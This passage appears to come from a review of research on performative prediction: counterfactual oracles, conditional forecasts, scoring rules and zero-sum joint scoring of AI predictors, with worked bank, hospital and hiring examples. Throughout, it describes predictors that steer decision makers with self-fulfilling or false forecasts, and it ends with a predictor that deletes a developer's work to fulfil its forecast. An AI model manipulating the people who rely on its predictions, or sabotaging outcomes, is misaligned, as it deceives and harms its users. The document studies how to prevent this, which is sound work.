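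Everitt and colleagues represent the scheme with a diagram that shows the world twice, once with the answer read and once with it unread. The reward depends only on the world where the answer is unread, and no arrow runs from the answer into that world. This removes the path that gave their stock-predicting system an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the method in machine learning terms. A developer trains the model as usual, but only on a random selection of new questions, and keeps its answers to those questions secret until the outcomes are known. The selection happens after the model answers, so the model can't treat training questions differently from the rest. The method doesn't need a reward function. Armstrong (2019) concluded in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and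 self-confirming predictions* that it also works with a plain sequence predictor.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scheme on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. The companies earn between 0 and 25 when no forecast is published. Publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6, the network learns to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would still be right after publication. The experiment confirms that the network learns to predict what a company would earn without a published forecast, but it provides little evidence about safety, because such a simple network has no way to search for a manipulative answer.

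### The perverse donor

Stuart Armstrong's example of a perverse donor shows why someone might want to know what would happen if the prediction were not read. The donor can give a charity up to £2 million and has already written a cheque for £1 million. Before handing it over, he asks the charity to predict his gift, then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing. If he instead gives £1 more than the prediction, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. Both results stay the same if the difference is a penny.

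Suppose the charity accepts any prediction within £1 of the gift. Every figure from zero to £2 million is then good enough. The same would be true if the original cheque had been for £50, so the charity can't learn from a self-confirming prediction what the donor would have given unprompted. A counterfactual oracle would predict £1 million, because that is what he gives when nobody hears a prediction.

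Armstrong doubts that such cases are common. Donors usually choose an amount for reasons that a prediction hardly affects. When predictions are self-fulfilling, as in politics, the result was often close anyway and the prediction only shifted it slightly. He is more worried about predictions that suggest a new course of action. Suppose a firm makes $100,000 a year. If a trusted AI system predicts that the firm will make nothing next year, the owner may close it. If the system predicts $10 million, she may cancel every safe project and stake the firm on the one gamble that could earn that much.

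### An answer about the wrong world

A counterfactual oracle's answer describes a world in which no one reads it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who ask a question already know they will read the answer, so if the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer "describes the wrong world".

How much this matters depends on the audience. For the bank, the oracle predicts 10 per cent, and printing that figure leaves the chance at 10 per cent. For the flu outbreak, if the risk without any warning is 80 per cent, the oracle predicts 80 per cent, and publishing that figure cuts the true risk to 32 per cent. As a public forecast, the prediction is wrong by 48 points. It is still useful to an official who wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, but to learn how much a warning would help, she would need a prediction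 conditional on the warning.

Heitzig instead proposes letting people read the answer but having the oracle report a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Whether readers adopt the whole range, a narrower part of it or none of it, the resulting true probability must lie inside the range. The oracle reports the smallest range that meets this condition, so it has no choice over what to report.

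Suppose the chance of a bank run is 30 per cent without a forecast, and a printed range never moves depositors further than the individual figures in it would. The oracle then reports "10 to 30 per cent". The upper end is the chance without a forecast, and the lower end is the fixed point that yearly retraining would reach from there. If the chance without a forecast were 65 per cent, the range would be 65 to 90 per cent, with the fixed point at the upper end.

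The method needs estimates of how people would react to many answers that the oracle never gives. Outcomes can be observed only for the answer it does give, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the rest. The range also depends on the chance of a run if people see no forecast, which hidden answers are meant to measure.

### The cost of hiding answers

People can't use the forecasts that the lottery hides. If a country votes every four years and the lottery hides one forecast in a hundred, the oracle is scored on one election every 400 years on average. Hiding half the forecasts would raise that to one every eight years, but people would then go without half the forecasts they asked for.

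Scoring a hidden prediction also sometimes requires someone to act without having read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a hidden prediction about whether a medical treatment works can be scored only if somebody tries the treatment.

Developers could train mostly on old records and use hidden answers only to correct the model. But Rubi and Johannes note that the model may learn different things from the two kinds of data. Old records may come from a time before anyone used such a model, whereas a hidden answer shows what happens when people who normally read the model's answers don't see one of them.

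*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which the erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. But nobody observes what happens after an erasure, so errors in that part of the planning model may go unnoticed.

A missing answer can itself affect the outcome. Suppose it alarms depositors and raises the chance of a run from 10 to 40 per cent. The oracle learns to answer 40, which correctly predicts what follows a missing forecast but is not what the editor wanted to know. There would be far fewer runs if the newspaper had never printed forecasts, and when it prints 40, the true chance becomes 35.5 per cent.

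### Other forecasts in the same world

An editor whose forecast is hidden will be tempted to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out, because the first oracle would then be scored in a world where people had read a second oracle's answer. If the lottery hides one answer in a hundred, people would read the second answer 99 times out of 100, so nearly every scored outcome would follow a published forecast.

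Rubi and Johannes expect that people would ask again, perhaps by rewording the question or splitting it into parts. Answers to related questions can also reveal the hidden prediction. To be safe, the newspaper would have to stop asking about the subject until the outcome was known, which would take ten years for a ten-year forecast.

With several predictors, the same problem arises even if nobody asks twice. Rubi and Johannes give the example of two AI companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices on the assumption that nobody will read its own prediction but that people will read the other one. The only stable pairs of predictions are fixed points.

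The bank example shows how this could happen. Suppose two newspapers serve the same town, and each has its own oracle and a lottery that hides one forecast in a hundred. When the first paper's forecast is hidden, depositors still read the second paper's, so the first oracle learns to predict how they react to it. The second oracle learns from the first in the same way. If both start by forecasting a 70 per cent chance of a run, runs follow about 71 per cent of the time, and both forecasts rise. After enough rounds, both reach about 88 per cent, although the chance of a run would be 10 per cent if neither paper printed a forecast.

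A shared lottery that hid both forecasts at once would solve this, but rival companies would have to agree to use it. It would also have to cover any other forecaster whose predictions depositors read.

Asking about a different imaginary world doesn't easily help. If the oracle predicts a world in which it doesn't exist, people there may build another oracle and ask it the same question. Rubi and Johannes consider a world where oracles are impossible, but that world might be too different from ours to be useful, and developers can't collect outcomes from it for training. They also suggest a world in which a simpler predictor with a fixed set of answers replaces the oracle. This would keep the imagined world closer to ours and stop the search for fixed points, provided the oracle can't influence what replaces it.

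### What hidden answers teach a model

Rubi and Johannes conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one exactly to the extent that it is consequence-blind, and that scoring only hidden answers doesn't guarantee consequence-blindness. They compare the oracle to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about fiction, but the person may choose the answer that will most impress their friends. Likewise, an oracle asked about a world in which its answer is not read could choose that answer for its effect on the real world, for instance to get easier questions later.

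They would prefer a model that doesn't know anyone will read its answers, but keeping a model ignorant of its influence is much harder than hiding some of its answers. The hidden-answer scheme removes the reward for making a prediction come true, so training on its scores creates no pressure to do so. However, the scheme doesn't determine what the trained model seeks.

Hubinger and colleagues propose a test for self-fulfilling predictions. The tester tells a model that people will try to do whatever it says, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The tester then repeats the question but tells the model that people will ignore its answer. If the model favours simple experiments only when told that people will follow its answer, it may be choosing predictions that are easy to fulfil. The test is informative only if the model believes the tester.

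Even if a model fails that test, the bank example shows that accuracy scoring doesn't have to reward influence. With the same forecasts and scoring rule, a forecast of certain ruin scores best in one column of the table and worst in the other. The columns differ only in which outcomes the newspaper uses for scoring, so the incentive comes from that choice and not from accuracy itself. The Predictor proposed by Bengio and colleagues relies on the same fact, but its answers don't have to be hidden because its developers don't use the effects of released answers to train or select it.

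## Predictions conditional on how people respond

A hidden answer describes what happens when nobody reads the forecast, but a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know what will happen if she does and if she doesn't. A *conditional forecast* gives a separate set of probabilities for each possible response, so people can read it and act on it without making it wrong.

*Joint Scoring Rules*, a paper by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, illustrates the advantage of conditional forecasts with an intensive care unit that gives extra care only to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. The patients in the example have a 90 per cent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. No single forecast is therefore correct, and the best-scoring one, exactly 70 per cent, leaves patients without the care. A conditional forecast that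 gives both figures is correct whatever the hospital does, and doctors can see from it that the care would save seven patients in ten.

The forecaster may still have an incentive to give a false forecast. Suppose the hospital reads the conditional forecasts, chooses the option with the lower predicted death rate, and scores only the forecast for that option. Under the quadratic rule, an accurate forecast of 20 per cent with extra care earns an average score of 0.68, and an accurate forecast of 90 per cent without it earns 0.82. The forecaster therefore does best by forecasting a death rate above 90 per cent with extra care. The hospital then withholds the care, nine patients in ten die as forecast, and nobody tests the false forecast because no patient of this type receives the care.

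### When the response carries all the influence

Conditioning has to remove the forecast's effect on the outcome before anyone can worry about lies, and Boeken and colleagues work out when it does. They call an outcome *forecast-invariant*, given a response, if the forecast makes no further difference to it once the response is known. In symbols,

*P*(*Y* | *A*, do(*F*)) = *P*(*Y* | *A*),

where *Y* is the outcome, *A* is the response and do(*F*) means that the forecaster announces *F*. Their everyday example is the climate report that gives future temperatures for several levels of emissions. The report may change which level the world ends up with, but it does not change how warm the world gets at that level.

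The Covid-19 example has no correct unconditional forecast, but it has exactly one correct forecast that is conditional on how policy makers respond. The forecaster says that a wave is certain without social distancing and impossible with it. Policy makers choose distancing, no wave comes, and both parts of the forecast remain true.

Boeken and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a test based on a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. If every route from the forecast to the outcome passes through the recorded response, a correct conditional forecast exists for every system that fits the diagram. If some route bypasses the response, at least one system that fits the diagram has no correct forecast. A particular system with such a route may still have one, as the newspaper's bank does, but the diagram alone can't guarantee it.

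Public forecasts often fail this test. Suppose the newspaper forecasts the chance of a bank run with and without a government guarantee of deposits. The forecast can still frighten or calm depositors directly, and so change the chance of a run without affecting whether the government guarantees deposits. The newspaper could remove this effect by making the forecast conditional on how many depositors withdraw their money. But a run consists of withdrawals, so readers would learn almost nothing. Conditional forecasts work best when one person or body chooses the response and the outcome comes later, as in a hospital or a ministry.

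The theorem also assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both the response and the outcome. Suppose half the patients in intensive care look frail to their doctors, and that with extra care 30 per cent of the frail patients die and 10 per cent of the others. After an alarming forecast, the doctors give everyone extra care, and 20 per cent of those who receive it die. After a reassuring forecast, they give it only to the frail, and 30 per cent of those who receive it die. The death rate with extra care therefore depends on the forecast again. The hospital can fix this by recording frailty and forecasting for each group separately, but only if it knows that frailty is what matters. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

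### Misreporting the option nobody takes

In 2010 Othman and Sandholm published the standard example of how a conditional forecast can mislead. Their figures can be applied to a manager who will hire one of two software developers and wants a project finished on time. Anna has a 50 per cent chance of finishing on time and Ben has a 25 per cent chance, and an expert knows both figures. The manager hires whichever developer the expert forecasts is more likely to finish on time, and pays the expert by the logarithmic rule, based on the forecast for the person hired.

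If the expert is honest, the manager hires Anna and the expert's average score is ln 0.5, or about −0.693. If the expert says that Anna's chance is only 20 per cent and tells the truth about Ben, the manager hires Ben. The average score is then

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.562.

The expert benefits from the lie because Ben's result is easier to predict than Anna's. The lie also halves the manager's chance of getting the project on time. An audit would not expose the expert, because the forecasts for the people actually hired are perfectly calibrated.

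Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can solve this when a single expert advises a manager who always takes the option that looks best. No such rule both rewards honesty about the chosen option and ensures that the manager chooses the right one.

An asymmetric scoring rule can steer the forecaster toward the better outcome. Suppose the hospital uses a rule that gives an accurate forecast an average score of (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the chance of death. That average is 0.64 with extra care and 0.01 without it, so the forecaster has an incentive to make the prediction that leads to extra care. It is easy to decide which outcome should score higher when the only two are death and survival, but with thousands of outcomes someone would have to rank them all. Hudson wants a symmetric rule because people find it hard to specify their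 values in full.

Markets can create a different motive for the same lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, considers experts who earn money by improving on the previous forecast. Suppose a manager will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish on time. The market gives developer A a 60 per cent chance and developer B 80 per cent, and an expert believes the true figures are 70 and 80. She can't improve the forecast for B, so she earns nothing if the manager hires B. If she lowers B's forecast below 70 per cent and raises A's to 70, the manager hires A and she gets paid for correcting A's forecast. She therefore steers the manager towards the option whose forecast she can improve, whether or not it is the more predictable one.

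In these examples, the expert at least tells the truth about the option the manager takes. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) shows that even this can fail when people respond to forecasts in stranger ways. For example, an event might have a 50 per cent chance under one response and a 25 per cent chance under the other. The correct forecast leads people to choose the first response and earns an average score of 0.5 under the quadratic rule. A forecast of 40 per cent for both leads them to choose the second and earns a higher average score, 0.58, even though it overstates the chance under that response by 15 percentage points.

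Their impossibility theorem extends this to any proper scoring rule under which honest forecasts score higher for some sets of probabilities than for others, as they do under the quadratic and logarithmic rules. For each such rule, some pattern of responses lets a false forecast beat the correct one, even when every response has some chance of happening. The proof uses people whose response makes the outcome easier to predict only when they hear one particular false figure. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honest forecasts for every audience, but it doesn't show that ordinary decision makers react like this.

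### Other ways to pay one expert

In Chen and colleagues' solution, the manager chooses at random, giving every option some chance, and divides the expert's score by the probability she gave the option she chose. If she hires Ben with a probability of 1 in 100, the score for his forecast is multiplied by 100 when she hires him. The multiplication offsets how rarely she hires him, so on average the expert receives the sum of the scores for both forecasts, as if the manager had hired both developers. An honest expert averages −1.255 and one who understates Anna's chance averages −1.479, whichever developer is more likely to be hired.

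They also prove that the randomness is necessary. If the manager never takes some option, no payment scheme can make honesty about that option strictly better than lying. She can make bad choices rare, but the possible payouts then grow without limit. Hudson adds that people can't credibly commit to taking terrible options, and that very small probabilities would require enormous amounts of training data. The intensive care unit would occasionally have to randomly deny a patient care that cuts the risk of death by 70 percentage points.

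Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) proposed paying the expert according to how well things turn out for the decision maker. If an on-time project pays 1 and a late one pays 0, the expert earns an average of 0.5 when the manager hires Anna and 0.25 when she hires Ben, so the expert wants her to hire Anna. But the payment doesn't reward accuracy, because forecasts of 90 per cent for Anna and 10 per cent for Ben would lead to the same choice and the same pay as the true figures.

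Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus for accuracy that is too small to affect the choice. Suppose the manager knows that the two developers' chances differ by more than 0.2. She can then add a bonus of 0.2 times a quadratic score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The expert averages 0.65 by being honest and about 0.41 by getting Ben hired, and any inaccuracy about Anna lowers the average bonus.

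Both schemes need someone to define and measure how good each outcome is. Hudson points out that an outcome might change what the decision maker wants, or her ability to report what she wants. An expert paid according to how satisfied she says she is would gain from anything that made her report more satisfaction, whether or not it served her interests.

Boeken and colleagues' other solution directly removes the reward for making outcomes predictable. The average quadratic score is the score of an exact forecast minus a deduction for error. The first part is higher when the outcome is easier to predict, so they drop it and score the expert only on the deduction, which they call the *performative divergence*.

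The difficulty is that the manager doesn't know the true chance, *q*. She has to estimate the error from repeated outcomes that follow the same forecast and the same response. If the forecast is *p* and the event happens in a share *r* of *n* cases, an estimate of the squared error (*p* − *q*)² that is right on average is

(*r* − *p*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1).

The second term corrects for chance. Suppose a hospital forecasts a 20 per cent death rate for patients given extra care, and three of the ten patients who receive it die. The first term is 0.010 and the correction is about 0.023, so the forecaster's penalty is slightly below zero. This is reasonable because three deaths in ten could easily occur by chance if the forecast were right. The method needs at least two cases for each response that occurs, so it can't score a forecast of a single national election.

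This charge also works for unconditional forecasts, provided that a correct one exists. If the newspaper paid it, printing a 100 per cent chance of a bank run would no longer be the best option, because only forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would avoid the charge. But the newspaper would still have no reason to prefer 10 per cent to the other two. Likewise, in the hiring example, an expert who lies about Anna and tells the truth about Ben pays nothing, just like one who tells the truth about both.

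The table gives the expert's average reward under each scheme for honesty and for the lie about Anna.

| How the manager pays the expert | Honest about both | Says Anna's chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score for the person hired | −0.693 | −0.562 |
| The same score, with random hiring and reweighting | −1.255 | −1.479 |
| Share in the project's success | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Share in success plus a small accuracy bonus | 0.65 | 0.41 |
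| Charge for error only | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on the response also helps retraining reach a stable forecast. In the intensive care unit, retraining on overall death rates never settles on a figure. If the hospital instead fits separate figures for patients who had the extra care and those who didn't, it gets 20 per cent and 90 per cent respectively, whatever last year's model predicted. Boeken and colleagues prove that a single round of such retraining gives a correct and performatively stable forecast, which is also optimal when judged by its error alone. Their proof requires every response to keep occurring. Once the unit gives every patient of this type the extra care, new records provide no evidence of what would happen without it.

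### Two predictors and a zero-sum score

*Joint Scoring Rules* keeps a symmetric rule and a manager who always takes the best option, but adds a second predictor. Each predictor receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

*Sᵢ* = *s*(*pᵢ*, *q*) − average of *s*(*pⱼ*, *q*) over the other predictors.

Here *s* is an ordinary symmetric and strictly proper rule, *pᵢ* is predictor *i*'s forecast for the option the manager took, and *q* is the true chance under that option. The predictors' final scores add up to zero. If the manager hires Ben instead of Anna, the result becomes easier to predict, but both ordinary scores rise by the same amount and the subtraction removes the gain. A predictor can outscore its rival only by forecasting the same event more accurately.

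The manager also needs a way to combine conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, she judges each option by the most favourable forecast it receives and picks the one that looks best. The table shows the results for the hiring example, using logarithmic scores, when both predictors give truthful forecasts about Ben.

| First predictor on Anna | Second predictor on Anna | Manager hires | First predictor's score | Second predictor's score |
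|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Anna | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | Anna | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 20% | 20% | Ben | 0 | 0 |

A predictor that lies alone does not change the decision and scores worse than its rival. If both lie, Ben gets the job and both score zero, but either could gain 0.223 by switching to the truth. Both lying is therefore not an *equilibrium*, a set of forecasts from which no predictor can gain by changing only its own.

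The predictors might instead exaggerate Ben's chances. If both give him a 60 per cent chance, the manager hires him. One predictor can then correct its figure to 25 per cent without changing the decision, because the manager still acts on the other's 60 per cent. The predictor that corrects its figure outscores the other by about 0.253.

Hudson's Theorem 2 generalises these arguments. With two or more predictors that all know the true probabilities, honest reporting is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the option she would prefer if she knew the truth, and each predictor is honest about that option. Othman and Sandholm's result does not apply here because it covers only a single expert.

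The predictors have less incentive to report honestly on options that nobody takes. If one predictor badly misjudges such an option, its rival can gain by giving the option a high forecast so that the manager takes it. How well this threat deters false forecasts depends on the scoring rule. Suppose one predictor gives Ben no chance of finishing on time. Under the logarithmic rule, its rival could put Ben's chance at 51 per cent, get him hired and leave the first predictor facing an infinite loss. Under the quadratic rule, the rival's exaggeration would be penalised slightly more than the first predictor's error, so the false forecast could persist.

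A decision maker who wants reliable forecasts for several options can choose among them at random. In Chen and colleagues' setup, which has a single expert, she must give every option some chance of being chosen. Hudson proves that with zero-sum predictors, the decision maker can randomize only among options she finds acceptable and still get honest forecasts for all of them, as long as her way of choosing meets some mild conditions. The hospital would therefore never have to risk choosing an option it considered unacceptable.

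Precise conditions can also produce very long lists of options. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a diner who asks how much she would enjoy each restaurant but doesn't specify the dish. A predictor could still influence what she orders, for instance by forecasting a disappointing meal so that she picks something cheap. To prevent this, she has to list every dish at every restaurant as a separate option. She can search the list by splitting it in half, asking the predictors what would happen if she continued with each half, and keeping the better one. A thousand options take about ten comparisons. Hudson proves that the zero-sum score keeps the predictors honest throughout this search, even though early forecasts affect which questions she asks later.

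Theorem 5 shows that the zero-sum form is necessary as well as sufficient. A symmetric scoring rule must have this form if it can be paired with some decision rule to give these guarantees whatever the decision maker prefers. Hudson concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers who want them would have to build them in.

### Training with a gradient through the decision

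Hudson tested the scheme in a small simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random parameters determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with randomly generated preferences chose actions probabilistically, favouring those that looked best given the forecasts. The predictors were trained with cross-entropy loss.

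Ordinary gradient training treats the decision as fixed, so it would not have taught these models to manipulate anyone. Hudson therefore ran the gradient through the decision, calculating how a change in the forecast would shift the choice of action and how that shift would change the loss.

The first experiment compared this training alone with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy that made identical predictions. In the other, two predictions from the same model competed against each other. Hudson made them differ slightly by using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

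| | Accuracy on the chosen action | Accuracy across all actions | Decision maker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No zero-sum score | Rose the most | Rose at first, then fell sharply | Levelled off early, at a lower level |
| Either zero-sum version | Rose | Rose | Kept rising |

A developer who checked only the forecasts for chosen actions would have picked the manipulative model. The manipulation also reinforced itself, because the worse the model's forecast for an action was, the more it gained by steering the decision maker away from that action, and the less training corrected the forecast.

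In the second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate and compared the two zero-sum versions with removing the gradient through the decision. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the gradient. The dropout version reduced manipulation faster and further than either and left the decision maker better off, although only its advantage over removing the gradient was statistically significant. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the predictor with the more accurate forecast gains if the decision maker takes the action in dispute. The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score or added more predictors. Hudson concludes that zero-sum training can eliminate learned manipulation, though the comparison measures how much manipulation fell.

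The result for identical copies follows from the formula. The two forecasts always earn the same score, so their difference is zero under every action, and changing the action gains nothing. The remaining gradient only makes the forecast more accurate for the actions taken, and ordinary training already uses it. Competing with a copy therefore adds little for a model trained by gradients that treat decisions as fixed. The zero-sum score can help more when a system searches for high-scoring forecasts or when developers select models by their scores after deployment, but the experiments tested neither case.

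The simulation is good evidence that the mathematical result holds in actual training runs, including one in which the two predictions differ slightly. It does not involve people, language or real data, and Hudson lists more complex environments as future work.

### When the gains stop cancelling

The cancellation depends on the predictors having the same information. Suppose the first predictor has the true probabilities for both developers, while the second has no information about either and reports 50 per cent for both. The manager averages the two forecasts, which Theorem 3 allows when there are two predictors and her preferences are consistent in a standard sense. If the first predictor reports truthfully, Anna's average is 50 per cent and Ben's is 37.5. The manager hires Anna, and both predictors score zero because they gave the same forecast for her. If the first predictor instead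 reports 20 per cent for Anna, her average falls to 35. The manager then hires Ben, and the first predictor beats the second by 0.131. It gains by steering the manager towards the option where it has an information advantage, like the expert in Chen and colleagues' market.

Two copies of one model share the same information, so Hudson is less worried about that case. But for the copies to have an incentive to be accurate, each must also treat the other's forecast as fixed. A causal predictor does this, so it expects a more accurate forecast to beat its copy's. An acausal predictor expects its copy to answer exactly as it does, so its expected score is zero whatever it predicts, and it has no incentive either to manipulate the manager or to tell her the truth.

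A more basic objection is that a predictor may be able to do more than predict. Suppose both predictors give Anna a 50 per cent chance of finishing on time, and the first has access to her computer. It could lower its forecast to 1 per cent and delete her work. The manager still hires Anna, because the second predictor's forecast makes her look better than Ben, and the project is late. The first predictor's log score is then higher than its rival's by ln 0.99 − ln 0.5, or about 0.683.

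A single expert under the ordinary logarithmic rule would gain exactly as much from the same sabotage, so the zero-sum score does nothing to discourage it. The score cancels only changes that help both predictors equally, and a predictor that secretly fixes the result helps only itself. The market traders in Demski's story profit in the same way. The gain disappears if the rival foresees the sabotage and changes its own forecast to match, but the manager then depends on the foresight of a rival that is also a saboteur.

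In Boeken and colleagues' terms, the predictor's access to Anna's computer lets it influence the outcome while bypassing the manager's decision. The manager could add to the forecast the condition that nobody interferes with Anna's work, but she would then need a way to find out whether anybody had.
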